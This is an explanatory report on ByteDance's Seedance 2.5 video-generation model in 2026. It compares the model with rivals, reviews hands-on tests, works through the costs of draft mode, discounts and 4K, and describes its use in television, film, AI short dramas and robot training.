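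Alibaba's Wan 3.0 generates up to 30 seconds of 1080p video with sound, and accepts documents and web pages as well as the usual references. 黄 and 樊 describe Alibaba's approach as open. But Artificial Analysis named H3 and two Cosmos3 models as the leading open-weight models for silent image-to-video in October, so Wan 3.0's weights may not have been public.

Kling 4.0 comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Like Seedance 2.5, it generates 30-second clips, but it accepts 15 references to Seedance's 50. Its weights are closed, since Arena names H3, in third place, as the best open model. In early July, before either company released its 30-second model, DoNews cited an estimate that Seedance received more than 80 percent of daily spending on AI video and Kling about 14 percent.

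Google's Gemini Omni Flash generates about 10 seconds at a time and has closed weights. Google adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to the clips. The model takes text, images, sound and video as input and is free to use in YouTube Shorts, according to RCTV. For a short social media video, free access may matter more than a small difference in Elo score.

FLUX 3 Max, from the German company Black Forest Labs, was the newest of the leading models in Artificial Analysis' October ranking and had the lowest listed price of all 23 models. The ranking doesn't list the model's maximum clip length or mark it as open, and the company has often kept its strongest models closed.

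Even ByteDance's own apps have started to offer some of these alternatives. 黄 and 樊 found HappyHorse 1.1, H3 and Wan 3.0 alongside Seedance in Jimeng and Xiaoyunque. For a platform, a cheaper model that handles some tasks well is worth selling even if it doesn't beat Seedance at everything.

### Tasks that the votes leave out

Artificial Analysis compares 10-second clips, which both versions of Seedance can generate, so its ranking doesn't test the extra 15 seconds that version 2.5 offers. The close scores may mean that ByteDance improved the model very little, or that it mainly improved things the ranking doesn't measure.

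Image-to-video rankings also don't test how well a model combines several references. Each comparison starts from one picture, which already determines the character, the setting and much of the style. ByteDance's concert example needs 18 pictures with different roles. Kling 4.0 couldn't accept them all in one request, so a direct comparison would need a smaller version of the task. Arena has no separate ranking for reference-to-video. ByteDance tested Seedance 2.0's use of references on its own SeedVideoBench, but its launch post for 2.5 includes no such scores.

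Video editing has its own rankings. In August, Wan 3.0 led the ranking for editing with sound, with 1189 points from 5,225 votes, according to Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena*. RCTV recommends a specialised tool, Runway's Aleph 2.0, for editing existing footage. A user changes one frame, and the model carries the change through up to 30 seconds of 1080p video, even across several shots.

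Votes on editing are hard to interpret, though, because viewers can easily miss small unwanted changes that would matter to an advertiser who has already approved the rest of the picture.

A preference vote doesn't record what mistakes a model made. A model might win a pairing with a beautiful clip that ignores a camera instruction, or lose with a plainer clip that a director could use. Hands-on tests are much smaller, but they can show these mistakes.

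### A fox in a museum

The most detailed comparison with a rival appeared the day after the launch. 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026) compares MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 on three tasks, using the same long prompts for both and showing one result per model for each task.

The first prompt described a 15-second fantasy film in a natural history museum at midnight. A fox runs into the hall, watches a Tyrannosaurus skeleton come to life and touches its nose. The camera had to dive through the ribs of a whale skeleton, follow the fox from the side at a height of 20 centimetres, whip round to the dinosaur's skull, circle 270 degrees and finally pull back and rise. The film had to be a single take, with no cuts that could hide errors.

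| | MiniMax H3 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous take | Yes | No, it used cuts |
| Museum layout | Stable | Changed between shots, with the columns gone at the end |
| Dive through the skeleton | Missing | Present |
| Low shot of the fox | From behind instead of the side | From the side, as requested |
| Fox running | No real run | Yes |
| Skeletons at the end | The whale appeared as a complete animal | Several turned into living animals |

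The reviewers liked H3's film as a whole and concluded that H3 was better at giving a film the right look. Seedance carried out more of the individual instructions, so they judged it better at doing what the director had asked.

However, Seedance did not follow one of the prompt's most important instructions, the ban on cuts, even though ByteDance's singer and Peking Opera clips demonstrate continuous takes. The singer only has to walk from one place to the next, while the museum camera returns to the same hall from several angles, so the model has to keep the columns in the same places. This suggests that a complicated path through one space may be harder for Seedance than a long journey through several.

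The test conditions also differed. The reviewers used Seedance through the creation agent in Xiaoyunque, which produced 720p video, and H3 through a different service with other output settings. They warn against attributing every difference in sharpness to the models. An agent can rewrite a prompt or plan shots before it calls the video model, so Xiaoyunque might have introduced some of the cuts.

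### A drinks advert and a robot

The second task was an advertisement for two canned drinks. A dancer had to step out of the picture on a can, become three-dimensional, slide backwards and return to the can. H3 produced better lighting, matched the sounds of the can opening and the drumbeats to the picture, and rendered the closing slogan correctly. But it briefly showed the dancer both on the can and in front of it, and it ended with a close-up of the wrong can.

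Seedance's version looked less polished than H3's, but it handled the change from 2D to 3D more accurately and ended on the correct product. Neither model produced the backward slide, and Seedance showed a few small running steps instead. 虎嗅网 declared no winner. An agency that needs an attractive draft might prefer H3, while one that has already agreed on a storyboard with its client might prefer Seedance.

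Both models failed the third task completely. The reviewers asked for a training video of a two-armed robot, divided into four panels showing the views from cameras on the robot's head, on each wrist and above the table. The right arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the left arm, which had to place it on a green tray. Each event had to appear in all four panels within two frames of the same moment.

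H3 showed the same viewpoint four times. Seedance produced four different viewpoints, but the robot and its movements barely matched the prompt. A cube that moves slightly before the gripper touches it may not bother viewers of a drama, but a robot trained on such a video could learn to close its hand at the wrong moment.

H3 also cost roughly half as much as Seedance 2.5 for a larger picture. Its official price was 0.8 yuan a second at 2K, while Seedance 2.5's list price works out at about 1.5 yuan a second at 720p. The lower price makes H3's missed camera instructions easier to accept if the user has time to try again.

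### How often the model fails

Six tasks that 钛媒体 ran through Jimeng give a rough idea of the model's reliability. The sword-fight extension, the drinks advertisement and the robot-arm video each produced a clip with an obvious fault. In two other tasks, the content filter rejected the first prompt. 钛媒体 reported neither problem with the white-model task.

Three of the six results were faulty, but with so small a sample, the true failure rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. 钛媒体 concluded that the model was suitable for product displays, demonstrations and marketing, but that the test didn't show it could produce data for industrial simulation. The failed robot task at 虎嗅网 supports that caution.

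Other early impressions are less detailed. In another article on 钛媒体, a reviewer wrote that the model exceeded expectations, but mainly described ByteDance's own demonstrations. Kittl, which sells access to the model, reported that it preserves a supplied starting image very faithfully. That would be an improvement, since Seedance 2.0 scored far below Kling for preserving the first frame when copying a movement from a video.

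The outside tests partly support ByteDance's admission that complex movements and interacting subjects remain difficult. Seedance failed the robot task, which involved both because two arms had to handle one object without dropping or duplicating it. In 钛媒体's test, however, the two swordsmen fought fluidly, and their faces and weapons stayed consistent.

The difference may be how exact the contact has to be. A sword fight can look convincing if the blades meet at roughly the right moment, and there are many filmed fights to learn from, whereas a specific sequence of grips and releases has to be correct at every step. ByteDance Seed gives no failure rate for either weakness, so users can't tell from its post how many subjects a scene can safely include.

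### Why some teams kept using Seedance 2.0

Some professionals found Seedance 2.5 harder to use than 2.0 because it followed instructions more strictly. According to an August article on 钛媒体 about a Hangzhou company making an animated film, Seedance 2.0 would fill in details that a vague prompt left out. Version 2.5 tended to do only what the prompt said, so users had to describe the camera position, lighting and characters more precisely. Employees without training as directors could get worse results than before.

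黄 and 樊 reached a similar view in their own tests. They found version 2.5 followed precise instructions better and produced a more restrained picture. But they point out that someone has to organise the 50 references and write the long prompt. The extra control benefits people who already know what they want from a shot.

The Hangzhou team also found that, with both versions of Seedance, the same prompt could produce a noticeably different clip at 1080p or 4K than at 480p or 720p. The team tested prompts at low resolution to save money, but a successful test didn't guarantee a usable final clip. This is a general risk when a model generates a new video at each resolution instead of enlarging the one the user approved.

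The team went back to Seedance 2.0, partly because its results were more predictable and partly because the company penalised employees who used too much computing time without producing usable shots. Root-Nation's *Seedance 2.5 vs Seedance 2.0* (2026) also treats the two versions as current products for different jobs, with trade-offs in length, control, resolution and cost.

A small contractor in Zhengzhou used Seedance 2.5 for the shots most likely to impress a client, such as a character's first close-up or a large establishing scene, and switched to 2.0 or a cheaper model for the rest of the story.

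## Draft mode, price cuts and 4K, September to December 2026

In the autumn, ByteDance added a cheap preview mode to Seedance 2.5, offered discounts to large customers, and released a faster version and a 4K version. It was also testing Seedance Studio, a workspace for whole video projects.

### Seedance Studio

Jimeng and Doubao mainly generate individual clips. Seedance Studio, which was in a closed test in August, covers the whole process from planning an idea to the finished cut, according to 钛媒体's 16 September article *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*. After the user creates a project, the software works out the requirements, plans and organises the work, and generates and revises the clips.

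ByteDance has a commercial reason to build Seedance Studio. Many production teams now use an expensive model for difficult shots and cheaper ones for the rest, and the company that owns the workspace can influence which model they use for each shot. MiniMax released a competing workspace, MiniMax Design, after its H3 model, and it also offers Seedance there. Neither article describes a project that someone finished in Seedance Studio, so it is unclear how much of the work the software can take over.

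### The 57 percent saving

Draft mode arrived on 22 September, according to DoNews. It lets users make trial clips at 480p until one looks right, then generate the final version at 1080p. The idea wasn't new. Freepik advertises a draft mode for Seedance 1.5 pro, and in August CometAPI was advising customers to test each shot of 2.5 at 480p before paying for a higher resolution.

ByteDance calculates that draft mode saves 57 percent on a 5-second clip that takes four tries. Without it, the customer pays for four clips at 1080p. With it, the customer pays for four drafts and one final. If r is the price of a draft as a share of the price of a final, then:

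saving = 1 − (4r + 1) / 4 = 0.75 − r

A saving of 57 percent means that r is 0.18, so a draft costs 18 percent as much as a final.

Ordinary prices give almost the same number. A 480p frame has about 20 percent as many pixels as a 1080p frame, and sellers outside China charge slightly less per token at 480p. At Pika's standard rates, without its September promotion, a 480p clip costs about 18 percent as much as a 1080p clip. APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 moves to its own SeeDance25 group* (2026) lists end-of-August prices for a 5-second clip of $0.60 at 480p and $3.37 at 1080p. At those prices, four 1080p clips cost $13.48, while four 480p clips and one 1080p clip cost $5.77, or 57 percent less.

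ByteDance's figure is therefore correct, but it doesn't seem to include any special discount for drafts. Customers could have saved just as much in August by making their trials at 480p. Draft mode is an improvement only if the final video resembles the chosen draft more closely than a newly generated one would.

The saving also depends on the number of tries. The table uses the price of one 1080p clip as its unit.

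| Tries | All at 1080p | Drafts and one final | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 18% more |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.36 | 32% less |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.72 | 57% less |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.80 | 72% less |

ByteDance also says draft mode nearly doubles the speed. If that refers to the same four tries, the total time falls by a little less than half, so a draft takes at least a quarter as long as a final.

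### Whether the final matches the draft

ByteDance has published no figures on how closely final videos match their drafts. A film studio that tried the 4K version said it could "regenerate" a satisfactory draft in 4K, according to 钛媒体's *火山引擎启动Seedance 2.5 4K 企业试用*, but a regenerated video could still differ from the draft. The Hangzhou animation team got different clips from the same prompt at different resolutions, but this was before draft mode existed, so it doesn't show whether draft mode solves that problem.

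ByteDance hasn't disclosed how it turns a draft into a larger video. The simplest method would reuse the prompt, references and random noise, but a larger picture needs a larger grid of noise, so the result could still differ from the draft. Feeding the draft itself into the network would keep the result closer to it, much as the refiner in Seedance 1.0 enlarged a 480p video and added detail. The layout and movement would then probably stay the same, though faces and textures might change.

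Some faults can't show up in a draft. A face that fills a tenth of the frame's height is 48 pixels tall at 480p, 108 at 1080p and 216 at 4K. The user can judge framing, pace and action from the draft, but not teeth or the lettering on a label.

Draft mode would save less if the final videos often failed to match their drafts. If only half of the finals were usable, the customer would need two on average, and the saving on four tries would fall from 57 to 32 percent. If fewer than about three in ten were usable, draft mode would cost more than making all four tries at 1080p.

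### Discounts for large customers

In the spring, ByteDance had more demand than it could serve. Users waited 8 to 10 hours for a clip on the first day of Seedance 2.0's full release, and Jimeng raised its prices several times. One creator calculated that the price of a 15-second clip rose from about 0.65 yuan to as much as 5.03 yuan with the fast queue, DoNews reports. Even companies with annual contracts worth ten million yuan could hardly get a direct discount on the API.

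By August and September, the sales staff were offering discounts themselves, according to 钛媒体. One reseller said customers could get up to 45 percent off Seedance 2.0 and 12 percent off 2.5. The discount on 2.5 was for companies that spent close to a million yuan a month. Another reseller quoted prices for 2.5 of about 0.60 yuan a second at 480p (list price about 0.68) and 1.36 yuan at 720p (list price about 1.51).

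ByteDance negotiated these discounts privately and did not change its public price. *字節跳動開放平價影片模型 API 生成成本大砍逾三成* (葉, 2026) reports that BytePlus still charged $10.70 per million tokens for the full model in mid-November, the same as in August.

Some platforms charged far less than ByteDance. In August, the production platform SkyProduction cut its price for 2.5 at 720p to 0.4 yuan a second, according to 伊 (2026), *AI短剧工具单价降至0.4元/秒 SkyProduction同步上线长视频及本地化功能*. That is about a quarter of the list price. Unless SkyProduction had a much better deal than the resellers described, it was probably selling at a loss to attract customers.

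The reseller who described the discounts blamed them on MiniMax's H3. A person close to ByteDance told 钛媒体 that Volcano Engine had expected Seedance sales to keep growing, but revenue had recently begun to fall. The person estimated that H3 had taken about 20 percent of customers, mainly smaller ones such as advertisers and makers of 2D content, who don't need realistic human movement. Demand was also weakening because the market for AI short dramas had peaked and its big producers had started to watch their costs.

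These accounts come from unnamed people, and ByteDance doesn't publish Seedance's revenue. But the size of the discounts fits the explanation about H3. A director who makes animation and game videos found that H3 matched Seedance 2.0 for that work at less than half the cost, but was limited to 15-second clips. ByteDance cut prices most on 2.0, which H3 could replace, and least on 2.5, which makes clips twice as long.

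H3 was not always cheaper in practice. One company spent 150,000 yuan to run it on its own machines but sometimes waited nearly two hours for a polished clip, so it kept buying Seedance, which was faster.

### A cheaper Seedance and a cheaper rival

On 12 November, ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 Flash, which it says is about twice as fast as the full model. The API followed on 15 November. 杨 and 葉 give Flash's price and limits, shown here beside the list prices and limits of the other two models.

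| | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 Flash | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per second at 720p | 0.99 yuan | 0.99 yuan | 1.51 yuan |
| Longest clip | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Images, videos, audio clips | 9, 3, 3 | 10, 5, 5 | 30, 10, 10 |
| Highest resolution | 4K | 720p | 4K |

Flash costs the same as Seedance 2.0 did at list price. ByteDance says Flash follows prompts better than 2.0 and produces better movement and sound, but gives no scores. If that is right, customers who stayed with 2.0 to save money can get a better model and longer clips for the same price, as long as they don't need more than 720p.

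Less than two weeks later, Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which also generates 30 seconds of video at once. It costs 0.5 yuan a second at 1080p, and Sand.ai plans to open-source it. 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026) puts the price at a tenth of Seedance 2.5's. It is closer to a seventh, since Seedance 2.5 costs about 3.40 yuan a second at 1080p, at 70 yuan per million tokens. The same article reports that MAGI-2 scored higher than Seedance 2.5 in Artificial Analysis' image-to-video ranking.

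### The 4K version

Some reports in June, including BestHub's *ByteDance Unveils Seedance 2.5*, had already said that version 2.5 would support 4K. On 22 October, ByteDance began a 4K trial with 20 studios and directors around the world, who had to use the model on specific productions. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) counts about 20 works in the trial. The formal release on 23 October was still limited to selected business customers, according to 第一财经's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026). Volcano Engine opened the 4K API to everyone on 16 November, according to 凤凰网's *火山引擎宣布Seedance 2.5 4K API全面开放* (2026).

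ByteDance gave this version special training on facial expressions, small movements and fine detail, and calls it the strongest model of the 2.5 generation. The company hasn't said what footage it used or how much. *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 4K 模型* (杨, 2026) adds that in tests of dialogue scenes, viewers could more easily read unspoken emotions. The model also preserves the sharpness and colour of uploaded material better, including small print on posters and packaging.

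The first users were enthusiastic. The film company 洲荟影业 said the model reproduced the perspective of different lenses more accurately and blurred backgrounds more as a real cinema lens would. Tomorrow Film found that facial details stayed more consistent from shot to shot. DoNews published these comments in a very favourable article about Seedance in the film industry. ByteDance chose the testers, and none of them gave a failure rate or a side-by-side comparison with the 1080p version.

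The price is hard to establish because the reports on the release don't include one. The studio quoted by 钛媒体 said only that it was lower than expected. ByteDance's token formula allows an estimate for a 5-second clip:

3,840 × 2,160 × 24 × 5 / 1,024 = 972,000 tokens

At 70 yuan per million tokens, that is 68 yuan (about $10), and a 30-second clip costs about 408 yuan ($60). The studio's remark may mean that ByteDance charges less per token at 4K.

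Drafts save more when the final clip is in 4K. A 480p frame has 5 percent as many pixels as a 4K frame, so if the rate per token is the same, four 480p drafts and one 4K final cost 70 percent less than four 4K clips.

### What direct generation adds

Enlarging a finished 1080p clip to 4K can get small lettering wrong. A letter that would be 16 pixels tall in 4K is only 8 pixels tall at 1080p, and if an E and a B look alike at that size, the software may draw the wrong one.

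A model that generates the 4K picture directly can also use the prompt and the references. If the user supplies a sharp photograph of a drinks can, the model can take the lettering from it, whereas ordinary enlarging software receives only the blurred can in the video. This may explain why ByteDance emphasises small print in reference images.

The 4K version also has 10-bit colour, which helps with smooth surfaces such as skies. Suppose a sky gets steadily brighter from left to right and covers a tenth of the full brightness range. With 8-bit colour, about 26 levels cover 3,840 pixels, so each level forms a band about 150 pixels wide, which can be visible on a cinema screen. With 10-bit colour, the bands are about 37 pixels wide and the brightness steps between them are a quarter as large. Brightening the shot later is also less likely to make the bands visible.

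DoNews describes the 4K picture as natively generated, but ByteDance hasn't explained how the model produces it. If the model uses a second stage like Seedance 1.0's refiner, it enlarges a smaller picture with a network that can add plausible detail and may use the prompt and references. Customers can test the difference by enlarging a 1080p clip themselves and comparing its small text and faces with those in the 4K output.

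### Seedance Space and the reports about version 3.0

On 2 December, ByteDance launched Seedance Space, a model built on Seedance 2.5 that makes video for virtual reality headsets. It generates 180-degree stereoscopic video, with a separate picture for each eye (Lignel, 2026, *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset*). The two pictures have to show the same scene from slightly different positions. Any object that doesn't match between them will look wrong in depth or be uncomfortable to watch.

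ByteDance presented the model together with the PICO Space Pro, a headset that costs at least 13,499 yuan in China. According to the company's own figures from the product launch, a 20-minute film made with Seedance Space costs a fifteenth as much as one made with conventional filming and computer graphics, and takes a fifth of the time (李, 2026, *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space*). Consumers can use the model through an app called PICO Story, and professionals through a desktop program.

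Junie Lau, a filmmaker who works with AI, wrote on social media on 30 November that ByteDance would release the next main version, Seedance 3.0, in late December. Chinese media reported the post, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) repeated the claim on 1 December, noting that ByteDance had announced neither a date nor any features. The timing is plausible, since ByteDance has released a new version every two to six months since June 2025. But Lau's post is the only source for the date, and even ByteDance's own forecast for version 2.5 was wrong by several weeks.

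## Who used it: television, film, short dramas and robot training

By December 2026, two Chinese television series and a Hollywood feature had reportedly used Seedance for scenes shown to audiences. Much of this footage came from version 2.0, and several projects using 2.5 were still unfinished.

| Production | Version | What Seedance generated | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *早春晴朗*, series | 2.0 for the mudslide, otherwise not stated | 918 shots | Released |
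| *小城良方*, series | 2.5 for the seal, otherwise not stated | A seal, snow | Released |
| *Young Washington*, feature film | 2.0 | Water and other effects | Released 3 July |
| *Nightborne*, 13-minute short | 2.0 | Every shot | Released 21 July |
| "Dune 3" fan video | 2.5 | Not stated in detail | Published 17 September |
| *火山高校*, short of 10 to 12 minutes | 2.5 | Setting, costumes, extra students | No release reported |
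| *红色密码* and *峨眉*, series | Not stated | Not stated | Announced 18 October |

The fullest account of this work is a DoNews article from 17 November, the day after ByteDance opened the 4K API to everyone. It relies heavily on crews that work with Volcano Engine and hardly mentions failures.

### 918 shots in a television romance

*早春晴朗* ("Clear Skies in Early Spring") is a romance set in a modern city. DoNews credits Seedance with 918 shots totaling 46 minutes of the finished series, and reports that about 30 percent of post-production involved AI. The shots average three seconds, well under Seedance 2.0's maximum clip length, so the longer clips of version 2.5 would have made little difference.

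Many of the generated shots provide things viewers hardly notice, such as background buildings or the view from a car window. For a bonfire by the sea, the crew lit the set to suggest firelight while filming and added generated flames afterwards. The light on the actors was therefore real, which avoided a common problem with replaced backgrounds.

The mudslide was much harder because it combined flowing mud with colliding rocks, and filming a real one would have been dangerous. The crew used Seedance 2.0 and prepared a conventional version in case it failed, but chose the AI version. The director 陆贝珂, who discussed the series in a livestream, said an ordinary television budget would have forced the makers to cut the scene.

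Seedance 2.5 generated a shot of a seal lying on a bed for *小城良方* ("Small-Town Remedy"), a comedy set in north-eastern China, according to 全鸿锟, the head of the production company 神力视界. Conventional computer graphics would have needed more than ten stages and about six months. Seedance took two or three stages and no more than a tenth of the time, or about 18 days. The team still had to design the seal and find footage of real animals to guide its movement.

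The same series needed a wide winter landscape, but too little snow fell during filming and the area was too large for artificial snow. The crew generated snow with Seedance and added it to the footage, making near and distant flakes fall at different speeds to give a sense of depth.

No one seems to have independently counted the 918 shots or confirmed the time saved on the seal. 全's company also praised the 4K version of Seedance after an early trial, so it is not a neutral source.

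陆 said that productions used to commit most of their effects budget early, but now try to keep part of it until after filming because a better model may appear within a month. But this means a director may film the actors before anyone knows whether the effect will work. A conventional backup, like the one for the mudslide, reduces that risk but uses up some of the saving.

### Water for *Young Washington*

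Seedance 2.0 came out while the American director Jon Erwin was preparing to deliver *Young Washington*, a historical drama. According to DoNews, he spent the last two weeks before delivery using it to remake many of the effects. For a river scene, the actors had performed in a simple set built in a pit in Ireland, and Seedance generated the river, the splashes and the surroundings.

DoNews reports that one version of a water shot took about eight minutes to generate, while conventional effects can take months. These times aren't directly comparable, because the months include all the work up to an approved shot rather than a single attempt.

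An interview with Erwin in Variety, republished by Hiru News, supports part of this account. The crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland, filmed close-ups of the actors with artificial ice, and used AI for wider shots of the river. Erwin said that about 100 shots in the film used AI and that he employed five AI artists. He listed Luma, Amazon's Project Nara and Magnific as his tools but didn't mention Seedance. These platforms bring together several AI tools, which may have included Seedance, but the interview doesn't confirm it.

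DoNews also describes a faster way of working on set, in which footage can go to an AI system about 30 seconds after the camera stops. The director and actors can soon see the generated surroundings and adjust the next take. *Young Washington* finished filming before Seedance 2.0 appeared, so its crew can't have used Seedance this way.

Viewers and critics attacked the film's use of AI before its release, according to Tan's *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics* (2026). In D'Silva's *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* (2026), Erwin defended AI as safer for the actors and more affordable. He told Variety that some critics had mistaken conventional effects for AI, so complaints about individual shots are weak evidence of how good the generated ones were.

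### Blomkamp's and Tykwer's short films

Neill Blomkamp, the director of *District 9*, used Seedance 2.0 for every shot of *Nightborne*, a science fiction short based on a novel by Peter Watts. The characters' faces and voices came from real actors. 钟 (2026), in *Neill Blomkamp发布AI生成科幻短片Nightborne*, found the film's facial detail and physical consistency clearly weaker than those of conventional effects. Blomkamp called it a test and said he hoped to make a feature the same way.

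The German director Tom Tykwer, known for *Run Lola Run*, is combining live acting with Seedance 2.5 in *火山高校* ("Volcano High School"), a single continuous take. His team filmed actors in a real school with an ordinary camera, then used Seedance to change the colours, rooms and costumes and add an erupting volcano. Fewer than ten actors took part, but the school in the finished film is supposed to have several hundred students. At one point, three actors lean toward the camera, singing and gesturing, and Seedance turns them into about 20 people with different movements and expressions.

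Tykwer kept the live performances because he thinks accidental moments between people often move an audience most. The real footage also supplies the camera's path and the actors' timing, which are much of what is hard to generate with Seedance.

The length is a problem, however, because Seedance 2.5 accepts at most 30 seconds of source video, so a take of 10 to 12 minutes needs at least 20 to 24 generations. The filmed movement continues from one part to the next, but the generated costumes, volcano and extra students also have to match. The team told DoNews that Seedance could keep a room consistent when the camera turned away and back. DoNews doesn't explain how the team joins the parts, and there seems to be no independent report on the film.

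Smaller teams also finished work with 2.5. Two employees of the technology site ifanr (爱范儿) spent 12 days using Seedance and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to make a video that could pass for leaked footage of "Dune 3", according to the site's *用 Seedance 2.5 拍《沙丘 3》，我们替你把 AI 短片的坑全都踩过了* (2026). The video appeared a month after ByteDance's agreement with the MPA, which suggests that the new safeguards still allowed some imitations of well-known films.

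### The film support programme of 27 September

Volcano Engine announced a support programme for filmmakers on 27 September, during the Pingyao International Film Festival in China. It is open to features, series, animation and short films from any country. DoNews reports that a project can receive support worth up to a million yuan, including free computing, publicity and technical help. The programme also helps with copyright protection and the rules on using people's faces, which matters because ByteDance's filters can block pictures of real actors.

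A project that received the full million yuan in computing could generate about 82 hours of 1080p video at the August list price, enough for more than 100 attempts at every shot in 46 minutes of finished footage. Most projects will probably receive less, and the publicity may count toward the total. If ByteDance values the computing at list price, the support costs the company less than its stated value.

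The first two projects are *红色密码* and *峨眉*, short series from China's state broadcaster that will combine live filming with Seedance. Neither had come out by mid-November. Filmmakers who receive this support have a reason to praise the model, so their comments will need the same caution as those from the 4K trial.

### What an AI short drama costs

Short dramas, made of brief episodes and watched mostly on phones, are the largest market for AI video in China. The founder of a production company told 钛媒体 that an ordinary AI drama costs 50,000 to 80,000 yuan, including staff, while a longer one for a streaming platform costs at least 200,000 to 300,000. A live-action short drama often costs 400,000 to 500,000 yuan. Seedance can cut that cost by about three quarters because the producer doesn't have to hire a full cast, crew and locations.

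The founder's company limits spending on AI models to a third of the total budget. 李小年's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们* (2026) puts the usual cost of realistic AI drama at 800 to 1,000 yuan per finished minute. At 900 yuan, the middle of that range, the limit is 300 yuan per finished minute, or 5 yuan per second.

At list prices for 720p, 5 yuan buys 3.3 seconds of video from Seedance 2.5, or about 5 seconds from Seedance 2.0 or 2.5 Flash. A producer with a budget of 5 yuan per second of finished video can therefore afford about three attempts at each shot with the full version of 2.5. MiniMax's H3 can cost as little as 0.1 yuan a second, according to 钛媒体, which would allow about 50 attempts.

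李小年 reports that Seedance 2.0 raised the share of usable clips from 20 to 90 percent. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts per usable clip falls from 5 to 1.1. At the price of Seedance 2.5, a usable second would then cost 1.68 yuan instead of 7.55, which is within the 5-yuan limit.

李小年 doesn't explain where the 90 percent comes from. In ByteDance's own test, the motion was rated usable in 98 percent of clips but satisfactory in only 67 percent. A clip with good motion can still be useless if the actor looks in the wrong direction or the room doesn't match the previous shot.

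A film director may reject many more clips than someone making a low-budget drama. Kévin Mendiboure generated 3,229 shots over 242 hours for his short film *Catacombs* (Dean, 2026, *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*). He finished it before Seedance 2.5 existed, so the figure illustrates the work involved in AI filmmaking but doesn't measure this model's failure rate.

### More dramas than viewers have time for

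Only about 2 percent of Chinese short dramas become hits, according to 钛媒体. A company that makes 50 has about a 64 percent chance of at least one hit if the results are independent. Those 50 dramas cost about 3.3 million yuan at 65,000 yuan each, compared with 22.5 million for live-action dramas at 450,000 each. This explains why producers made more video when it became cheaper.

The strategy works less well when every company follows it. China's broadcasting regulator counted nearly 550,000 new short dramas in the first ten months of 2026, about 1,800 a day, and more than 94 percent were AI dramas. Viewers had no more time to watch them, and advertisers didn't increase their budgets at the same rate. Many also repeat the same plots about revenge, rebirth or a despised son-in-law.

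Producers tried to sell their dramas abroad, partly because China had tightened controls on realistic AI dramas. In April and May, even weak dramas could earn money abroad, but by July the foreign market was crowded too. Some platforms paid a dollar or less per 10,000 views. At a dollar, a drama that cost 60,000 yuan to make would need almost 90 million views to break even.

One team made five dramas for foreign viewers. Several reached 20 to 30 million views within two weeks and one passed 40 million, but together they earned less than 200,000 yuan. Producers who earn so little care more about the price per generated second, which helps explain ByteDance's discounts in the autumn.

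### Actors, crews and streaming platforms

AI's effect on jobs depends partly on what a production would have done without it. An ordinary drama would probably have cut the mudslide, so generating it may have replaced little work on set. A real bonfire would have required people to build it and keep it safe. AI replaces workers more directly in short dramas, because one person can now do work that used to require several people or even more than ten.

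Erwin argues that AI makes more productions possible. His series *House of David* employs about 600 people a year, and he told DoNews that it might never have started without AI tools. Runway describes how the makers used its tools for scenes in the series, so this isn't evidence about Seedance alone. AI was a fairly small part of the effects work, accounting for 73 of 850 shots, according to Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*. Erwin may be right that those shots made the series affordable, but only the producers could show this from their budget.

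Actors have more reason to worry about films that use AI for the whole cast. The director Paul Schrader plans to make *Three Guns at Dawn* with AI characters instead of well-known actors, according to The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Reveals ‘Three Guns At Dawn’ Will Be Made Entirely* (2026). Asked about the work this would take from actors, he said "those jobs are gone, babe". His plan isn't known to involve Seedance. Tykwer's method keeps the leading actors but could replace hundreds of extras. Conventional effects already replace some extras, and Erwin used them to enlarge the crowds in *Young Washington*.

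People who make AI dramas are losing jobs as well. A producer told 钛媒体 that her company had begun layoffs and that other teams she knew were shrinking. In the first half of the year, workers could get a raise by changing companies. By September, some were accepting lower pay and others couldn't find a new job. These are individual accounts and don't show how many jobs were gained or lost overall.

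李小年 argues that cheap AI dramas destroy the scarcity that made streaming platforms' exclusive series valuable. In July, ByteDance's free short-drama app Hongguo (红果) had 168 million daily users, according to Nomura, while iQiyi, Tencent Video, Youku and Mango TV had about 155 million combined. The four platforms began filming 28 long series in the first quarter of 2026, down from 53 two years earlier.

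But Seedance can't have started this decline. ByteDance launched Hongguo with free dramas in 2023, and iQiyi's revenue fell by 8 percent in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025, before Seedance 2.0 existed. In the first half of 2026, iQiyi's revenue was 12.5 billion yuan, about 8 percent below half of its 2025 total, so the fall hadn't clearly accelerated. AI may do more damage later, although the platforms can also use it to make their own series more cheaply.

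### Training workers, robots and cars

ByteDance named several industrial partners on the day it launched Seedance 2.5. 张 lists their uses:

- XCMG, a maker of construction machinery, generates training videos that show workers how to operate equipment and carry out procedures.
- The carmaker XPeng has added Seedance to its internal design platform, where designers use it to visualise products.
- 穹彻智能 generates videos of robots handling objects, adapted to different robot models, to add to its training data.
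- 微分智飞 generates scenes for flying robots, including obstacle avoidance and finding a way through a building.
- 灵初智能 is exploring uses in robotics.

Training videos are the easier case because an instructor can check them before workers see them. If a procedure changes, XCMG can edit the prompt and generate a new video instead of filming again. The instructor still has to check every step, because a convincing video could show someone opening a valve in the wrong order.

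A robot may have to practise picking up a cup thousands of times, which is slow and wears out equipment. ByteDance Seed says synthetic video can help train robots to perceive and handle objects, and can supply driving systems with rare situations such as extreme weather, which are dangerous or expensive to film. However, Seedance learned from existing video, so it may have seen few examples of the rare accidents that engineers most want it to generate.

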